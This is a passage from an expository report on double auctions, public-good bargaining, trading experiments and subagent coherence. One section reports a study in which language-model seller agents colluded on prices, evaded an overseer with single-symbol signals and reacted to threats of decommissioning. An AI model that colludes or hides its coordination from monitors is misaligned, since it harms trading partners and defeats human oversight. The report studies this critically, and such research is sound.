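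In equilibrium, every trader bids or asks three times its signal. No trader knows the state ω, but each trades as it would if it knew. If ω is 0.6, signals run from 0 to 0.6, the median signal is 0.3, and the price is 0.9. A trader with a signal of 0.4 reports 1.2 and ends up with a unit, which is worth 1.0 to it. A trader with a signal of 0.2 reports 0.6 and ends up without a unit, which would be worth only 0.8 to it.

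The rule works because a report matters only when it is close to the price. If a trader reports 3x and the price is 3x, the trader can infer that x is the median signal, so the state is 2x and the good is worth exactly 3x to that trader. Each trader can therefore choose its report as if it already knew what it would learn from the price.

Reny and Perry then proved that large finite markets come close to this ideal. If there are enough traders and they bid in small enough steps, such as cents, there is almost always an equilibrium in which very few units end up with the wrong traders. The proof requires that each trader's signal directly affect the good's value to that trader, even if only slightly. If the good were worth the same to everyone, there would be no gains from trade.

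Their theorem gives no rate, and it does not cover small markets. As with correlated private values, a trader in a small market may profit from bidding less after a better signal, because the signal also changes its beliefs about the other bids. Reny and Perry report an example with two buyers and seven sellers in which a trader's only best reply is to bid this way. But the other traders' strategies in the example are not in equilibrium, and Reny and Perry left open whether this can happen in equilibrium.

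Satterthwaite and colleagues give figures for small markets after adding noise to their model, so that each trader sees only a rough signal of its value. Traders must then guard against the winner's curse, the tendency of winning bidders to have overestimated the good's value. With four traders on each side and noise as variable as the personal terms, buyers bid 0.70 below their signals, compared with 0.34 below their values when they know them. Sellers, who ask for their true values when there is no noise, ask for 0.22 more than their signals.

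Only part of a buyer's adjustment is an attempt to lower the price. The rest is a sensible correction for the winner's curse, and it need not disappear as the market grows. For example, if there are always twice as many buyers as sellers, about two thirds of the signals fall below the price. A trader whose signal is near the price therefore has a higher signal than most, and part of it is probably noise. When such markets are very large, both buyers and sellers correct for this by reporting about 0.30 less than their signals. This does no harm because everyone adjusts by the same amount, so the ranking of traders stays the same.

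The next table covers markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, and gives the share of the gains from trade that is lost because buyers try to lower the price. Satterthwaite and colleagues measured this loss against the gains the same traders would achieve if they corrected for the winner's curse but ignored their influence on the price.

| Traders on each side | Traders know their values | Traders have noisy signals |
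|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 24% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 6% |
| 8 | 0.26% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 0.07% | 0.4% |

Noisy signals make strategic losses several times larger at each market size, but adding traders reduces them just as fast. A market with noisy signals needs about twice as many traders to do as well as one where traders know their values.

Noisy signals also cause a loss that the table doesn't include. In the same computations, the gains traders could achieve without strategic shading are about 29% lower with noisy signals than with known values, a difference that is nearly the same at every market size. The loss arises because some units go to traders who merely overestimated their value. No trading rule could avoid it, since nobody in the market has the information to correct these individual errors.

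The evidence for the quadratic rate is weaker here than for private values. Satterthwaite and colleagues call it a "numerical result" because their computations support it but they could not prove it. In their 2018 presentation, they prove that the strategic part of a buyer's adjustment shrinks as one over the market's size, assuming that equilibria of the simple form exist. Their 2022 article is about correlated private values.

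In computations with four traders on each side, Satterthwaite and colleagues made traders' tastes more alike by reducing the variance of the personal terms to a sixteenth, keeping the noise the same. Buyers then bid 2.64 below their signals, and sellers asked 2.33 above theirs. When tastes are this similar, the other side's willingness to trade mostly suggests that it knows something unfavourable, so both sides demand a wide margin. As the variance approaches zero, these adjustments grow without bound, but the gains from trade also vanish.

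Stronger results are also possible when a designer can choose the rules. *Double auction with interdependent values* proposes a mechanism for traders who each buy or sell several units. No trader can gain by lying if the others are honest, whatever signals the others have. The mechanism never runs a deficit, and its outcome approaches efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

### How small each trader has to be

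The positive results all depend on each trader having little effect on the price. Having many traders usually ensures this, but not always. Any one of the buyers who share one value can move the price for the whole market by bidding less, even though each wants only one of m units.

Each trader also has to hold little information that the others lack, and a trader who buys or sells very little can still hold a lot. Suppose 100 sellers each have a unit that costs them 0.5, and 100 buyers each want one unit. A unit is worth the same to every buyer, either 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, and only one seller knows which value is correct.

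All 100 trades should take place in the first case and none in the second, for an average gain of 20. But the other 199 traders must submit the same bids and offers in both cases, and changing a single offer changes the number of trades in a double auction by at most one. The best the auction can do is let nearly everyone trade in both cases, which gains 40 half the time and loses 20 the other half. The average gain is about 10, half of what is available, and the same share is lost with a million traders on each side. In Reny and Perry's model, by contrast, every trader has a separate signal about the state, so the price can reflect the state without depending on any one trader.

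## Joint decisions, where more participants make agreement harder

A buyer who bids too little in a double auction may fail to get a unit, but most other trades still go ahead. Many group decisions instead produce a single outcome for everyone, as when a town builds a flood wall or a composite agent picks one course of action for all its subagents. A participant who understates its benefit still enjoys the result, as long as the others pay enough to fund the project. If each participant can refuse and the group must cover a cost that grows with its size, a worthwhile project becomes less likely to go ahead as more participants join.

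### Two participants and a hundred

Suppose a project costs 0.25 per participant, and each participant's value for it is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Values average 0.5, so the expected net gain from the project is 0.25 per participant. The participants report their values, go ahead if the reports add up to at least the total cost, and split the cost in proportion to the reports.

Suppose a participant values the project at 0.8 and expects the others to report honestly. In a group of 100, the others' reports add up to about 49.5, and the project needs only 25. If the participant reports honestly, it pays about 0.40, for a net gain of about 0.40. If it reports zero, it pays nothing and gains the full 0.80, with almost no risk of stopping the project.

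In a group of two, the project happens only if the reports add up to at least 0.50. If the participant reports zero, the other's value must be at least 0.50, and the participant's expected gain is 0.40. Reporting its true value raises the expected gain to 0.48. The best report is 0.50, the lowest that makes the project certain, which gives an expected gain of 0.53. The participant still understates its value, but it has a reason not to report less than 0.50.

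In the group of 100, everyone has the same incentive to report almost nothing, and if they all do, the project fails. Two results from around 1990 show that no voluntary rule for splitting the cost works in large groups.

### The factory and its neighbours

Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied a polluting plant that must compensate the people it harms. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. In their model, each participant privately knows how much a yes is worth to them, which may be negative, and these values are independent. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes tends to zero as the number of participants grows. Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example where this happens even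 though everyone knows a yes is efficient.

Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains both results with the example of a polluting factory. If residents have a right to clean air, the firm has to compensate each of them before it can operate, so they overstate the harm. This is the case Rob studies. If the firm has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop, so they understate the harm to pay less, and Mailath and Postlewaite's analysis implies that they will not raise enough. In both cases the existing arrangement survives, even when changing it would benefit the group as a whole.

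A numerical example shows why Rob's firm fails in a large town. Suppose each resident is equally likely to suffer harm worth 1 or no harm, and the factory earns 0.75 per resident.

With two residents, the factory should operate unless both suffer harm. If it operates, the firm can pay 1 to a resident who claims harm and 0.5 to one who does not. An unharmed resident who claims harm has a 50% chance of closing the factory, because the other resident may claim harm too. The false claim is therefore worth 0.5 on average, the same as telling the truth. The firm never pays more than the 1.5 it earns, so the efficient outcome is possible.

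With 100 residents, the factory should operate unless more than 75 of them suffer harm, which almost never happens. A resident who falsely claims harm is now almost certain to receive 1, so the firm must pay everyone about 1, harmed or not. These payments total about 100, but the factory earns only 75, so the firm cannot afford to operate. Yet the actual harm is about 50, so operating would create a surplus of about 25.

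### How fast the probability falls

For the project with uniform values, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the probability of going ahead. The bound is this report's own derivation, not a published theorem, and comes from applying the budget condition for the best trading mechanism to a joint decision.

Let c be the cost per participant and q the probability that the project goes ahead, given everyone's reports. A participant's virtual value is 2v − 1, the same as a buyer's in the uniform market. If W is the average of the n virtual values, a voluntary mechanism can cover its cost only if

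E[ q · (W − c) ] ≥ 0.

Write P for the overall probability of going ahead, which is the average of q. The condition then becomes c · P ≤ E[q · W]. Since values average 1/2, W has an average of 0, and its variance is 1/(3n). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the averages of the two squares:

E[q · W] ≤ √E[q²] · √E[W²] ≤ √P · √(1/(3n)).

The last step holds because q lies between 0 and 1, so q² is never more than q. Combining the two inequalities gives c · P ≤ √(P/(3n)), and therefore

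P ≤ 1/(3c²n).

If the project costs 0.25 per participant, it goes ahead at most 5.3% of the time with 100 participants and 0.5% with 1,000.

The true probability is far lower. With uniform values, the budget condition requires participants' values to average at least (1 + c)/2, or 0.625, across the cases where the project goes ahead, even though the project is worthwhile whenever the average exceeds 0.25. Under the best mechanism, the project goes ahead whenever the average value exceeds a cutoff set just high enough to meet the budget condition. The next table gives the results of this rule, using a normal approximation for the larger groups.

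| Participants | Project is worthwhile | Project goes ahead | Available gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 63% | 9% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 7% | 90% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.002% | over 99.9% |

A single participant loses nothing, because it only has to decide whether to pay 0.25. As the group grows, the two columns of probabilities move apart, until the project is almost certain to be worthwhile but almost certain not to happen.

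Virtual values average out to the lowest possible value under any distribution, not just the uniform one. In a large group, a voluntary mechanism can therefore charge each participant only about what someone with the lowest value would pay. If values ran from 0.3 to 1.3, everybody would agree to pay 0.25 and the project would go ahead. The project fails when some possible participants value it at less than their share of the cost. Likewise, the firm in the factory example had to compensate every resident as if that resident were one of those harmed.

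### Why the market comes out differently

Ten buyers and ten sellers in the uniform double auction lose about 0.26% of the available gains. Twenty participants in the joint decision lose 90% of theirs even under the best mechanism, although their virtual values follow the same formula as the buyers'.

More participants make a joint decision harder partly because it cannot leave out those with low values. In a large market, only buyers with values above about 0.5 and sellers with costs below it trade. Those buyers' virtual values average 0.5, as do the sellers' virtual costs, so the trades just cover the rents needed to keep traders honest. In the joint decision, the average virtual value is taken over everyone and is 0, which is less than the cost of 0.25.

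In a double auction, a trader's report decides almost nothing except their own trade, but that effect does not shrink as the market grows. In a joint decision, a report matters only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the decision. The chance of being pivotal approaches zero as the group grows, while the cost of admitting to a high value stays the same.

A shared project works more like a market if people who don't pay can be excluded. Suppose the project is a gated park that still costs 0.25 for each of the n participants, whether or not they enter. An entry fee of 0.50 attracts about half of them and raises 0.25 per participant, which exactly covers the cost. Participants with high values pay because they can't get in otherwise. The park opens, but half the available gains are lost because people with values below 0.50 stay out, even though admitting them would add no cost.

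### Projects whose cost does not grow

In the examples so far, the cost rises in proportion to the number of participants. But a warning siren may cost the same whether it serves a hundred households or a thousand. Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, studied such fixed-cost projects, keeping both the right to refuse and the requirement that honesty be an equilibrium. He proved that as the number of participants grows, the best level of the public good achievable under these constraints approaches the efficient level, provided that the efficient level stays bounded.

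In the uniform example, a voluntary mechanism can raise at most about 0.23√n on average, which it does by going ahead whenever the average value exceeds 1/2. One participant's report changes such a close decision with probability of order 1/√n, so each participant will pay an amount of that order, and all n together pay on the order of √n.

With 100 participants this is about 2.3, and with 10,000 it is about 23. At a cost of 0.25 each, the totals needed are 25 and 2,500, so the shortfall widens. If the total cost is fixed at 1, however, the project goes ahead under the best mechanism about 67% of the time with 10 participants, 91% with 100 and 98% with 1,000. Larger groups therefore do worse only if the total cost grows faster than the small contributions that people make to influence the decision.

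### What correlation can do

Much here depends on whether the participants' values are independent. In *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, Pesendorfer (1998) considered residents whose views of a plant are correlated, perhaps because they have all read the same scientific findings. He found that in large groups the plant can operate whenever it should, even though every resident is free to refuse and none ever has to pay, provided the budget only has to balance on average.

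The mechanism compensates residents only if all of them claim harm. An unharmed resident infers from their own case that harm is not widespread, so they consider a unanimous claim very unlikely and expect to gain little from claiming harm falsely.

The payments can far exceed the factory's revenue. Suppose the example again has 100 residents and revenue of 75, but the probability of harm is unknown and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Pesendorfer's formula then gives each resident about 28.5 if all 100 claim harm. This happens about 1% of the time, and the payments total 2,850 even though the factory does not operate. Someone outside the group has to bear this risk. If payments must balance every time, Pesendorfer shows only that the probability of going ahead remains positive in a large group, which is weaker than showing that the decision is efficient.

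Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, doubt that such correlation is typical. They argue that people may know a lot about their neighbours, but surveys and news reports give everyone similar information about the group as a whole, so someone's own value is little help in predicting the average. They prove that bargaining still fails in large groups when correlation is local in this way. As the group grows, the decision and each person's payment approach constants that don't depend on what anyone reports, so compensation can't be targeted at those who lose. If anyone who expects to lose can veto the change, it doesn't happen.

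Lehrer and Neeman's theorem requires an anonymous mechanism, which uses the number of people making each report but not their identities. A designer who knew who was close to whom could in principle use one neighbour's report to check another's. Lehrer and Neeman reply that keeping such records would be impractical in a large group. That is reasonable for a town but less convincing for a small organisation, where people often know who knows what.

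Oil fields offer some evidence of this problem. Owners of separate plots above one reservoir can "unitise" it, or run it as a single unit, and Lehrer and Neeman say this is generally agreed to be efficient. They cite Libecap and Wiggins's finding that as late as 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, up to 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unitised. This fits the theory, but it doesn't separate the effect of private information from that of other obstacles, such as the cost of negotiating.

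### Giving up the right to refuse

The impossibility disappears if participants cannot refuse. In the uniform project with 100 participants, the average value is almost certain to exceed 0.25, so an authority could build the project and charge everyone an equal share without using any reports. A large group with independent values can therefore easily find out whether the project is worthwhile, and the difficulty lies in getting everyone's consent.

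In a small group, or when the decision is close, the reports do matter. d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, constructed a mechanism that makes the efficient decision and balances its budget every time, for any number of participants. Economists call it the expected-externality mechanism. For each participant i, it calculates gᵢ, the total net benefit that the others can expect given i's report. Participant i then receives

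gᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ gⱼ,

where the sum covers everyone else. Each participant's gᵢ thus comes in equal parts from the others, and all the payments cancel out.

Honesty is an equilibrium because a participant's own expected benefit plus gᵢ equals the group's expected total, which is highest when the decision is based on true values. What participant i pays depends only on the others' reports, so i cannot change it by lying. The simplest version assumes independent values, but d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also prove a version for finitely many possible values under a weaker condition.

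This efficiency leaves participants with low values worse off. In the uniform project with two participants who share the cost equally, one with a value of 0 expects to lose about 0.135, mostly because it has to pay its share of the cost half the time. In a large group, no single report affects the others much, so the payments almost cancel and everyone pays about 0.25. The quarter of participants with values below 0.25 then lose 0.125 each on average, and the rest gain 0.375 each on average. The total gain is large, but part of it comes at the expense of participants who would have refused to take part.

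The designer also needs beliefs about the participants to calculate gᵢ. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, extended the mechanism to groups in which a common shock shifts everyone's values. The extended mechanism is still efficient and balances its budget, but he showed that no mechanism can do both and also meet a weak robustness requirement.

A vote requires much less of the designer. Ledyard and Palfrey (2002), in *The approximation of efficient public good mechanisms by simple voting schemes*, studied referenda in which people vote yes or no on a project. If the yes votes exceed a preset threshold, the project goes ahead and everyone pays an equal share of the cost. They found that for each interim efficient mechanism, some referendum achieves nearly the same total welfare in a large population. A mechanism is interim efficient if no other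 feasible mechanism would do better for some participants, given what each knows about its own value, without doing worse for others.

In the uniform project, about 75% of the group have values above 0.25 and therefore vote yes. With 100 voters, a simple majority is nearly certain to approve the project, so the referendum captures almost all the available gains.

The threshold has to suit the distribution of values, because a vote does not record how strongly people feel. Suppose 40% of a large group value the project at 1 and the other 60% value it at 0.20, with the cost still 0.25 each. The average value is 0.52, so the project is worthwhile, but a simple majority vote would reject it, while a threshold of one third would approve it. *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms* (Ledyard and Palfrey, 1990), an earlier working paper, showed that when there are only two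 possible values, a vote with a suitable threshold can always produce an efficient decision. The required number of yes votes depends on how much weight the designer gives to the welfare of high-value and low-value participants.

A referendum treats losers much as the expected-externality mechanism does in a large group. Someone who values the project at 0 pays 0.25 and gets nothing back. A higher threshold protects more of the losers but blocks more worthwhile projects, and a threshold of 100% gives every participant a veto again, which makes agreement harder as the group grows.

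Agreeing before values are known can soften the conflict between efficiency and consent. Goldluecke and Schmitz (2018) point out that in a two-party version of Rob's problem, the efficient outcome is possible if the parties sign a contract before the affected party learns how much the pollution will harm it. In the uniform project, each participant would expect to gain about 0.25 before learning its value, so all would agree to be bound. Those who turned out to have low values would still lose and would want to leave, so the agreement works only if they cannot leave.

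Neeman keeps the right to refuse but changes what happens when someone uses it. In his version of the factory, the firm has the right to produce up to a set level, and residents can refuse to allow more. A resident then has a reason to overstate the harm, to win compensation for extra production, and a reason to understate it, to pay less for a reduction. At a suitable level these incentives can offset each other, and voluntary bargaining can be efficient. Neeman shows that when voluntary bargaining can't be efficient, the right level keeps the necessary coercion small.

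The suitable level depends on the participants' preferences and beliefs, which a legislator may not know. Neeman answers that when efficient levels exist, they form a range, so a small error may not matter. But in a large town with independent values, the efficient amount of production is nearly predictable. Choosing the right level would then largely decide how much to produce before any bargaining began, and the people harmed by that level would have had no veto over it.

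## Experiments with human and computer traders

The theorems on double auctions assume that traders work out an equilibrium and play it. Real traders have to guess how others will bid, and some may be reluctant to misstate their values. Researchers can test how much this matters in the laboratory. Because they assign each subject a value or a cost and pay out the profit from trading, they know which trades were worth making.

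### One buyer and one seller

Much of the evidence comes from the sealed-price game. When traders' values are uniformly distributed, the game's linear equilibrium realises 84% of the available gains, the most that any voluntary, self-financing procedure can achieve. The results of Radner and Schotter's eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* roughly matched that equilibrium. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) followed individual traders through 50 rounds each, in settings where theory predicts large misreports, and found that their bids and offers agreed well with the theory.

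*An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information* (Sopher and Sopher, 2012) reports results for the standard uniform case, with values and costs between 0 and 100. Eighteen subjects played 49 periods, with a new partner and a newly drawn role each time, so nobody could build a reputation. The pairs captured 73% of the available gains, which looks like a clear shortfall from 84%.

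But the subjects misreported less than the equilibrium requires. On average,

- a buyer with value v bid 0.87v − 1.25, compared with 0.67v + 8.33 in equilibrium, and
- a seller with cost c asked 0.91c + 11.01, compared with 0.67c + 25 in equilibrium.

A buyer with a value of 90 bid about 77 instead of the equilibrium bid of 68, and a seller with a cost of 10 asked for about 20 instead of 32. Two traders who bid and asked this way would trade whenever the gain exceeded 14 to 18 points, while the equilibrium requires a gain of 25.

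These lines are hard to reconcile with the 73%. Pairs who followed them exactly would realise about 93% of the gains, or about 90% with the scatter implied by the regressions. Such pairs would complete about 71% of worthwhile trades, which is much closer to the reported figure. If the 73% is really a share of trades, it should be compared with the 56% of worthwhile trades that take place in equilibrium, and the subjects did better than the theory predicts. Either way, the percentages should be treated with caution, because Sopher and Sopher call their paper preliminary and ran only one session of each treatment.

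People do not always find the best equilibrium, even where one is fully efficient. *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) pairs a seller whose cost is 10 or 70 with a buyer whose value is 30 or 90, each with probability one half. The impossibility theorem does not apply because there are gaps between the possible values. In the efficient equilibrium, the low-cost seller and the low-value buyer both name a price of 30, and the high-cost seller and the high-value buyer both name 70, so every worthwhile trade takes place.

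Subjects did not settle on these prices. They had little incentive to, since the buyer with a value of 30 and the seller with a cost of 70 earn nothing from any trade. The seller with a cost of 10 expects a profit of 30 whether it asks for 30 or 70, but asking for 70 loses the trade with the low-value buyer.

Possajennikov and Saran also matched some subjects with a computer that always named its true value. Efficiency did not fall, and the subjects misreported about as much as before. In theory, the chance of meeting such a naive partner should have eliminated the efficient equilibrium, because traders could gain by misreporting more to exploit that partner. A model in which traders learn from experience, with some random error, explained the subjects' behaviour better than any equilibrium did.

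### When the buyer and seller can talk

In theory, the 84% limit applies even when traders talk before bargaining, but real bargainers exceed it. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), buyers and sellers communicated before submitting their prices. They achieved efficiency above the equilibrium level, especially when they met face to face.

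They attribute the improvement to "dyadic" strategies, in which the pair coordinates on one price that reflects both values. In the linear equilibrium, a buyer with a value of 60 bids 48 and a seller with a cost of 40 asks for 52, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 20. If both reveal their figures and agree on 50, they trade. The buyer could have claimed a value of 50 and pushed for 45, so the agreement depends on people passing up some chances to profit from a lie. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication to study these exchanges.

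The timing of conversation also seems to matter. In Sopher and Sopher's experiment, subjects who chatted by computer before learning their values captured 81% of the gains, compared with 73% for those who didn't chat. Those who chatted after learning their values captured 70%.

Traders who talked after learning their values did pass on some information. A buyer's bid rose by 0.9 points for every 10 points of the seller's cost, and a seller's offer rose by 1.4 points for every 10 points of the buyer's value. But the seller's response works against trade, because a buyer who revealed a high value faced a higher offer. Misreports were also larger than without talk. Traders who talk before learning their values have nothing to hide, and can agree on a general policy, such as always bidding close to their values. With one session per treatment, the difference between 73% and 70% could easily be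 due to chance.

Sopher and Sopher also tested a formal agreement that Kalai and Kalai had proposed. If both traders opted in, they reported their values and split the gain equally. Pairs offered the agreement captured 87% of the gains when they decided whether to opt in before learning their values, and 82% when they decided afterwards. Conversation raised these figures to 90% and 84%. Only about 55% of pairs opted in. The agreement works because the experimenter reveals both true values once the trade is over. Ordinary traders have no such check on each other, so these results are for an easier problem than the one in the theorem.

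### Sealed bids with several traders

A sealed-bid market with several buyers and sellers comes closest to the conditions of the convergence theorems. Cason and Friedman tested a call market of this kind in *Price Formation in Single Call Markets* (1997). They drew new values and costs every period so subjects could not learn the right price and repeat it. Some subjects traded against other people, and some against robots that played the equilibrium strategies.

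Several qualitative predictions held, especially against the robots. But when Cason and Friedman changed the rule for setting the price, subjects reacted less than the theory predicts. The predicted reaction is strong. For example, in a uniform market with four traders on each side, a buyer with a value of 0.5 should bid 0.40 if the price is the highest that clears the market and 0.50 if it is the lowest.

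The bids and offers were also closer to the true values than the equilibrium predicts, particularly when subjects had experience. This improves efficiency, since smaller misreports block fewer trades. The lines that Sopher and Sopher fitted for two traders differ from the theory in the same way.

In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, two-party bargainers continued to shade their bids even when honesty was a dominant strategy, meaning they had nothing to gain by misreporting. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for sellers in a buyer's bid double auction, and the main theorem on that auction assumes that they report truthfully. Together, the studies suggest that many people shade moderately out of habit, even where the theory calls for a lot of shading or none.

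Suppose traders in a very large uniform market followed the same bidding lines as Sopher and Sopher's subjects, however many rivals they had. Buyers with values above about 58 and sellers with costs below about 42 would trade, whereas honest reporting would put both cutoffs at 50. The market would lose about 2.6% of the available gains, compared with about 7% for a single pair following the same lines. Adding more traders would not reduce the loss below about 2.6%.

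An experiment could therefore find higher efficiency in larger markets even if no trader adjusted to market size. To confirm the theory, it would also have to show that misreports shrink as the number of traders grows. In the uniform buyer's bid auction, the theory predicts that buyers will bid a third below their value with two traders on each side and about 8% below with twelve, a difference large enough to measure. The experiments described so far vary the opponents, the price rule and whether traders can talk, so they don't test this prediction.

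Confirming the quadratic rate from the gains themselves would be much harder. With twelve traders on each side, equilibrium misreports reduce the available gains by 0.18%. Careless bidding that destroyed one trade of average value every hundred rounds would reduce them by nearly as much. Experiments can measure how people behave in markets of four or ten, but the rate of convergence in markets of hundreds has to come from theory or computation.

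### Markets that stay open

The best-known market experiments instead use the continuous double auction. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, describes it as a market where any seller can submit an offer and any buyer can submit a bid at any time. A trade occurs as soon as an offer is at or below the highest current bid. *Double Auction Markets with Stochastic Supply and Demand Schedules* (Kagel, 2004) compares the performance of the continuous double auction with that of the call market.

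The tradition goes back to Smith's *Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). Smith gave each seller a minimum price and each buyer a maximum price, which together fixed the supply and demand curves. In his first eight experiments, each subject could trade one unit per period. A session had several periods of five to ten minutes. Prices in such markets tend to approach the level at which supply equals demand, a result economists have since reproduced under a wide range of conditions.

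This success does not directly support the theorems on sealed bids. A trader in Smith's market sees others' bids and offers, can improve its own before the period ends, and typically meets the same supply and demand in the next period. After a few periods, it has a good idea of the price at which others will trade. In the theorems, each trader acts once, based on its own value and the distribution of everyone else's values.

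Public information and second chances also help when trades happen all at once. In *Call Market Experiments*, Plott and Pogorelskiy (2016) ran markets where subjects could trade several units. Each trading day had two calls, and everyone could watch the orders arrive before each call. The markets approached the competitive outcome over time. A trader who failed to trade at the first call could learn from its price and try again at the second, which the one-shot auction does not allow.

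### Traders who bid at random

Smith's subjects were people with some understanding of markets. In 1993, Gode and Sunder instead used "zero-intelligence" programs that submitted random bids and offers under minimal constraints, usually that a buyer never bids above its value and a seller never asks for less than its cost. According to *Trading Institutions in Experimental Asset Markets*, double auctions for goods still tended to reach high efficiency. The rules of the market can therefore produce much of the efficiency that economists had credited to the traders.

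A calculation shows where some of the efficiency comes from. Suppose one buyer and one seller from the uniform case have only one chance to trade. The buyer bids at random between 0 and its value, and the seller asks at random between its cost and 1. They realise about 23% of the available gains, compared with 84% in equilibrium.

When random traders can try repeatedly, a buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.3 have about an 11% chance of trading on each attempt and about a 90% chance over 20 attempts. With unlimited attempts, they trade whenever there is a gain. A strategic trader who knew that more attempts were coming might hold out for a better price, but a random trader never does, so the experiment leaves out the behaviour that causes the bargaining loss.

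With more traders, the rules also tend to let the buyers who value the good most trade first, even though no buyer is trying to outbid the others. For example, a random bid by a buyer with a value of 0.9 is higher than one by a buyer with a value of 0.5 about 72% of the time. The sorting is imperfect, so a seller with a high cost sometimes takes a trade that a seller with a lower cost should have made.

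A market can also be highly efficient without its traders finding the right price. For the pair above, trades at 0.31 and 0.59 create the same total gain and differ only in how they divide it. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, call Gode and Sunder's result a fundamental discovery, but contrast the convergence of human traders with the randomness of robots. The constraints on random bids are not enough to explain why people's prices settle down.

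Some ability to learn can bring computer traders' prices close to the competitive level. In *Price Formation in Double Auctions*, the traders act on beliefs about how others will respond to their bids and offers. After several periods, their prices come close to that level and the market becomes fully efficient.

One side may do much better than the other even when a market is close to efficient. In *The Competitive Market Paradox*, Gjerstad (2006) ran double auctions with human and automated traders and varied how quickly the automated ones made bids and offers. Buyers and sellers often earned substantially different profits, although prices varied little and the markets were close to efficient. Relative inefficiency depends only on the total gains, so it does not reflect how those gains are divided.

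### Language models and collusion

Traders who can coordinate with their own side have another way to influence the price. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, studied this with language models as traders. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers had a cost of $80 per lot. Each agent was told its own figure and asked to earn as much as possible over 30 rounds.

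Each agent could trade one lot per round. After each round, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest offers and set the price of each trade midway between the two. The agents saw past bids, offers and trades, and kept notes from one round to the next. Agrawal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the agents and ran ten sessions in which sellers could message one another and ten in which they could not.

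Sellers who could communicate asked for higher prices, and their offers grew more alike during the session. A second language model read the sellers' private reasoning, but not their messages, and found more signs of coordination when they could communicate. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for a higher trade price is weaker than the evidence for coordination.

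The sellers gained nothing overall. Their total profit was $451 with messages and $613 without, though the intervals for these totals overlap too. An efficient market would make 150 trades per session. Dividing profit by the average margin gives an estimate of how many took place, which the last column below uses. The estimate is rough because the average price does not give more weight to rounds with more trades.

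| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated share of gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 53% |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 29% |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 39% |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 15% |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 | 19% |

Even without messages, the agents appear to have missed nearly half the gains, whereas equilibrium misreports lose only about 1% in a uniform double auction with five traders on each side. The comparison is imperfect because all the buyers in this experiment have the same value and all the sellers have the same cost. As in the earlier example of buyers who share one value, an agent that holds out does not lose its place to a rival. Convergence theorems that rely on independent values do not cover this case.

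It also makes collusion harder to identify from prices. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is midway between the two valuations. But five buyers and five sellers are willing to trade at any price from $80 to $100, so supply equals demand throughout that range. Sellers could get an average of $90.52 by bargaining hard, without colluding. The messages and reasoning are better evidence of collusion.

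Oversight reduced coordination but did not end it. Agrawal and colleagues warned the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their licences for colluding. If the overseer gave the highest collusion rating, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time. Some then sent a single symbol, such as a downward arrow, which the others could read as a signal to lower their offers. The average price fell to $86.24.

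Pressure for profit had a stronger effect. In a message, the company's chief executive told sellers that they would be "decommissioned" if their margins were too low. Average prices rose to about $96, whether or not there was an overseer. The message mentioned the average price of completed trades but not their number, so a seller could satisfy it by making a few expensive trades. Some of the increase may therefore be a reasonable response to the instructions rather than collusion.

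Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers compromised more with buyers than GPT-4.1 sellers, and their trades averaged $88.63, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers. A mixed group of sellers earned the most, $638, though the intervals again overlap. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may bargain differently.

Algorithms can also collude without sending messages. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that two bidders using Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, came to collude in repeated auctions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) adapts their setting to language models. Two bidders value an item equally, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. In a single auction, both should bid the full value, which leaves neither with a profit. When the auction repeats, each bidder learns after every round what bid would have won, so it can notice when the other starts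 competing and respond in later rounds.

Who communicates with whom seems to matter more than how much they communicate. Talk between a buyer and a seller helped people find trades that sealed bids would have missed, whereas messages among the language-model sellers coincided with higher asking prices and apparently fewer trades. Agrawal and colleagues always used five sellers, so their results do not show whether a larger group would find it harder to keep prices high.

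## Whether subagents can bargain their way to coherence

Researchers in AI alignment have debated what a composite agent would become if its subagents captured all the possible gains from trade. One answer is that the subagents would make deals until the composite agent was coherent, meaning that it behaved as if it were maximising a single expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes' scores on one scale. This answer assumes that the subagents find every deal that would benefit them all, but private information can prevent that.

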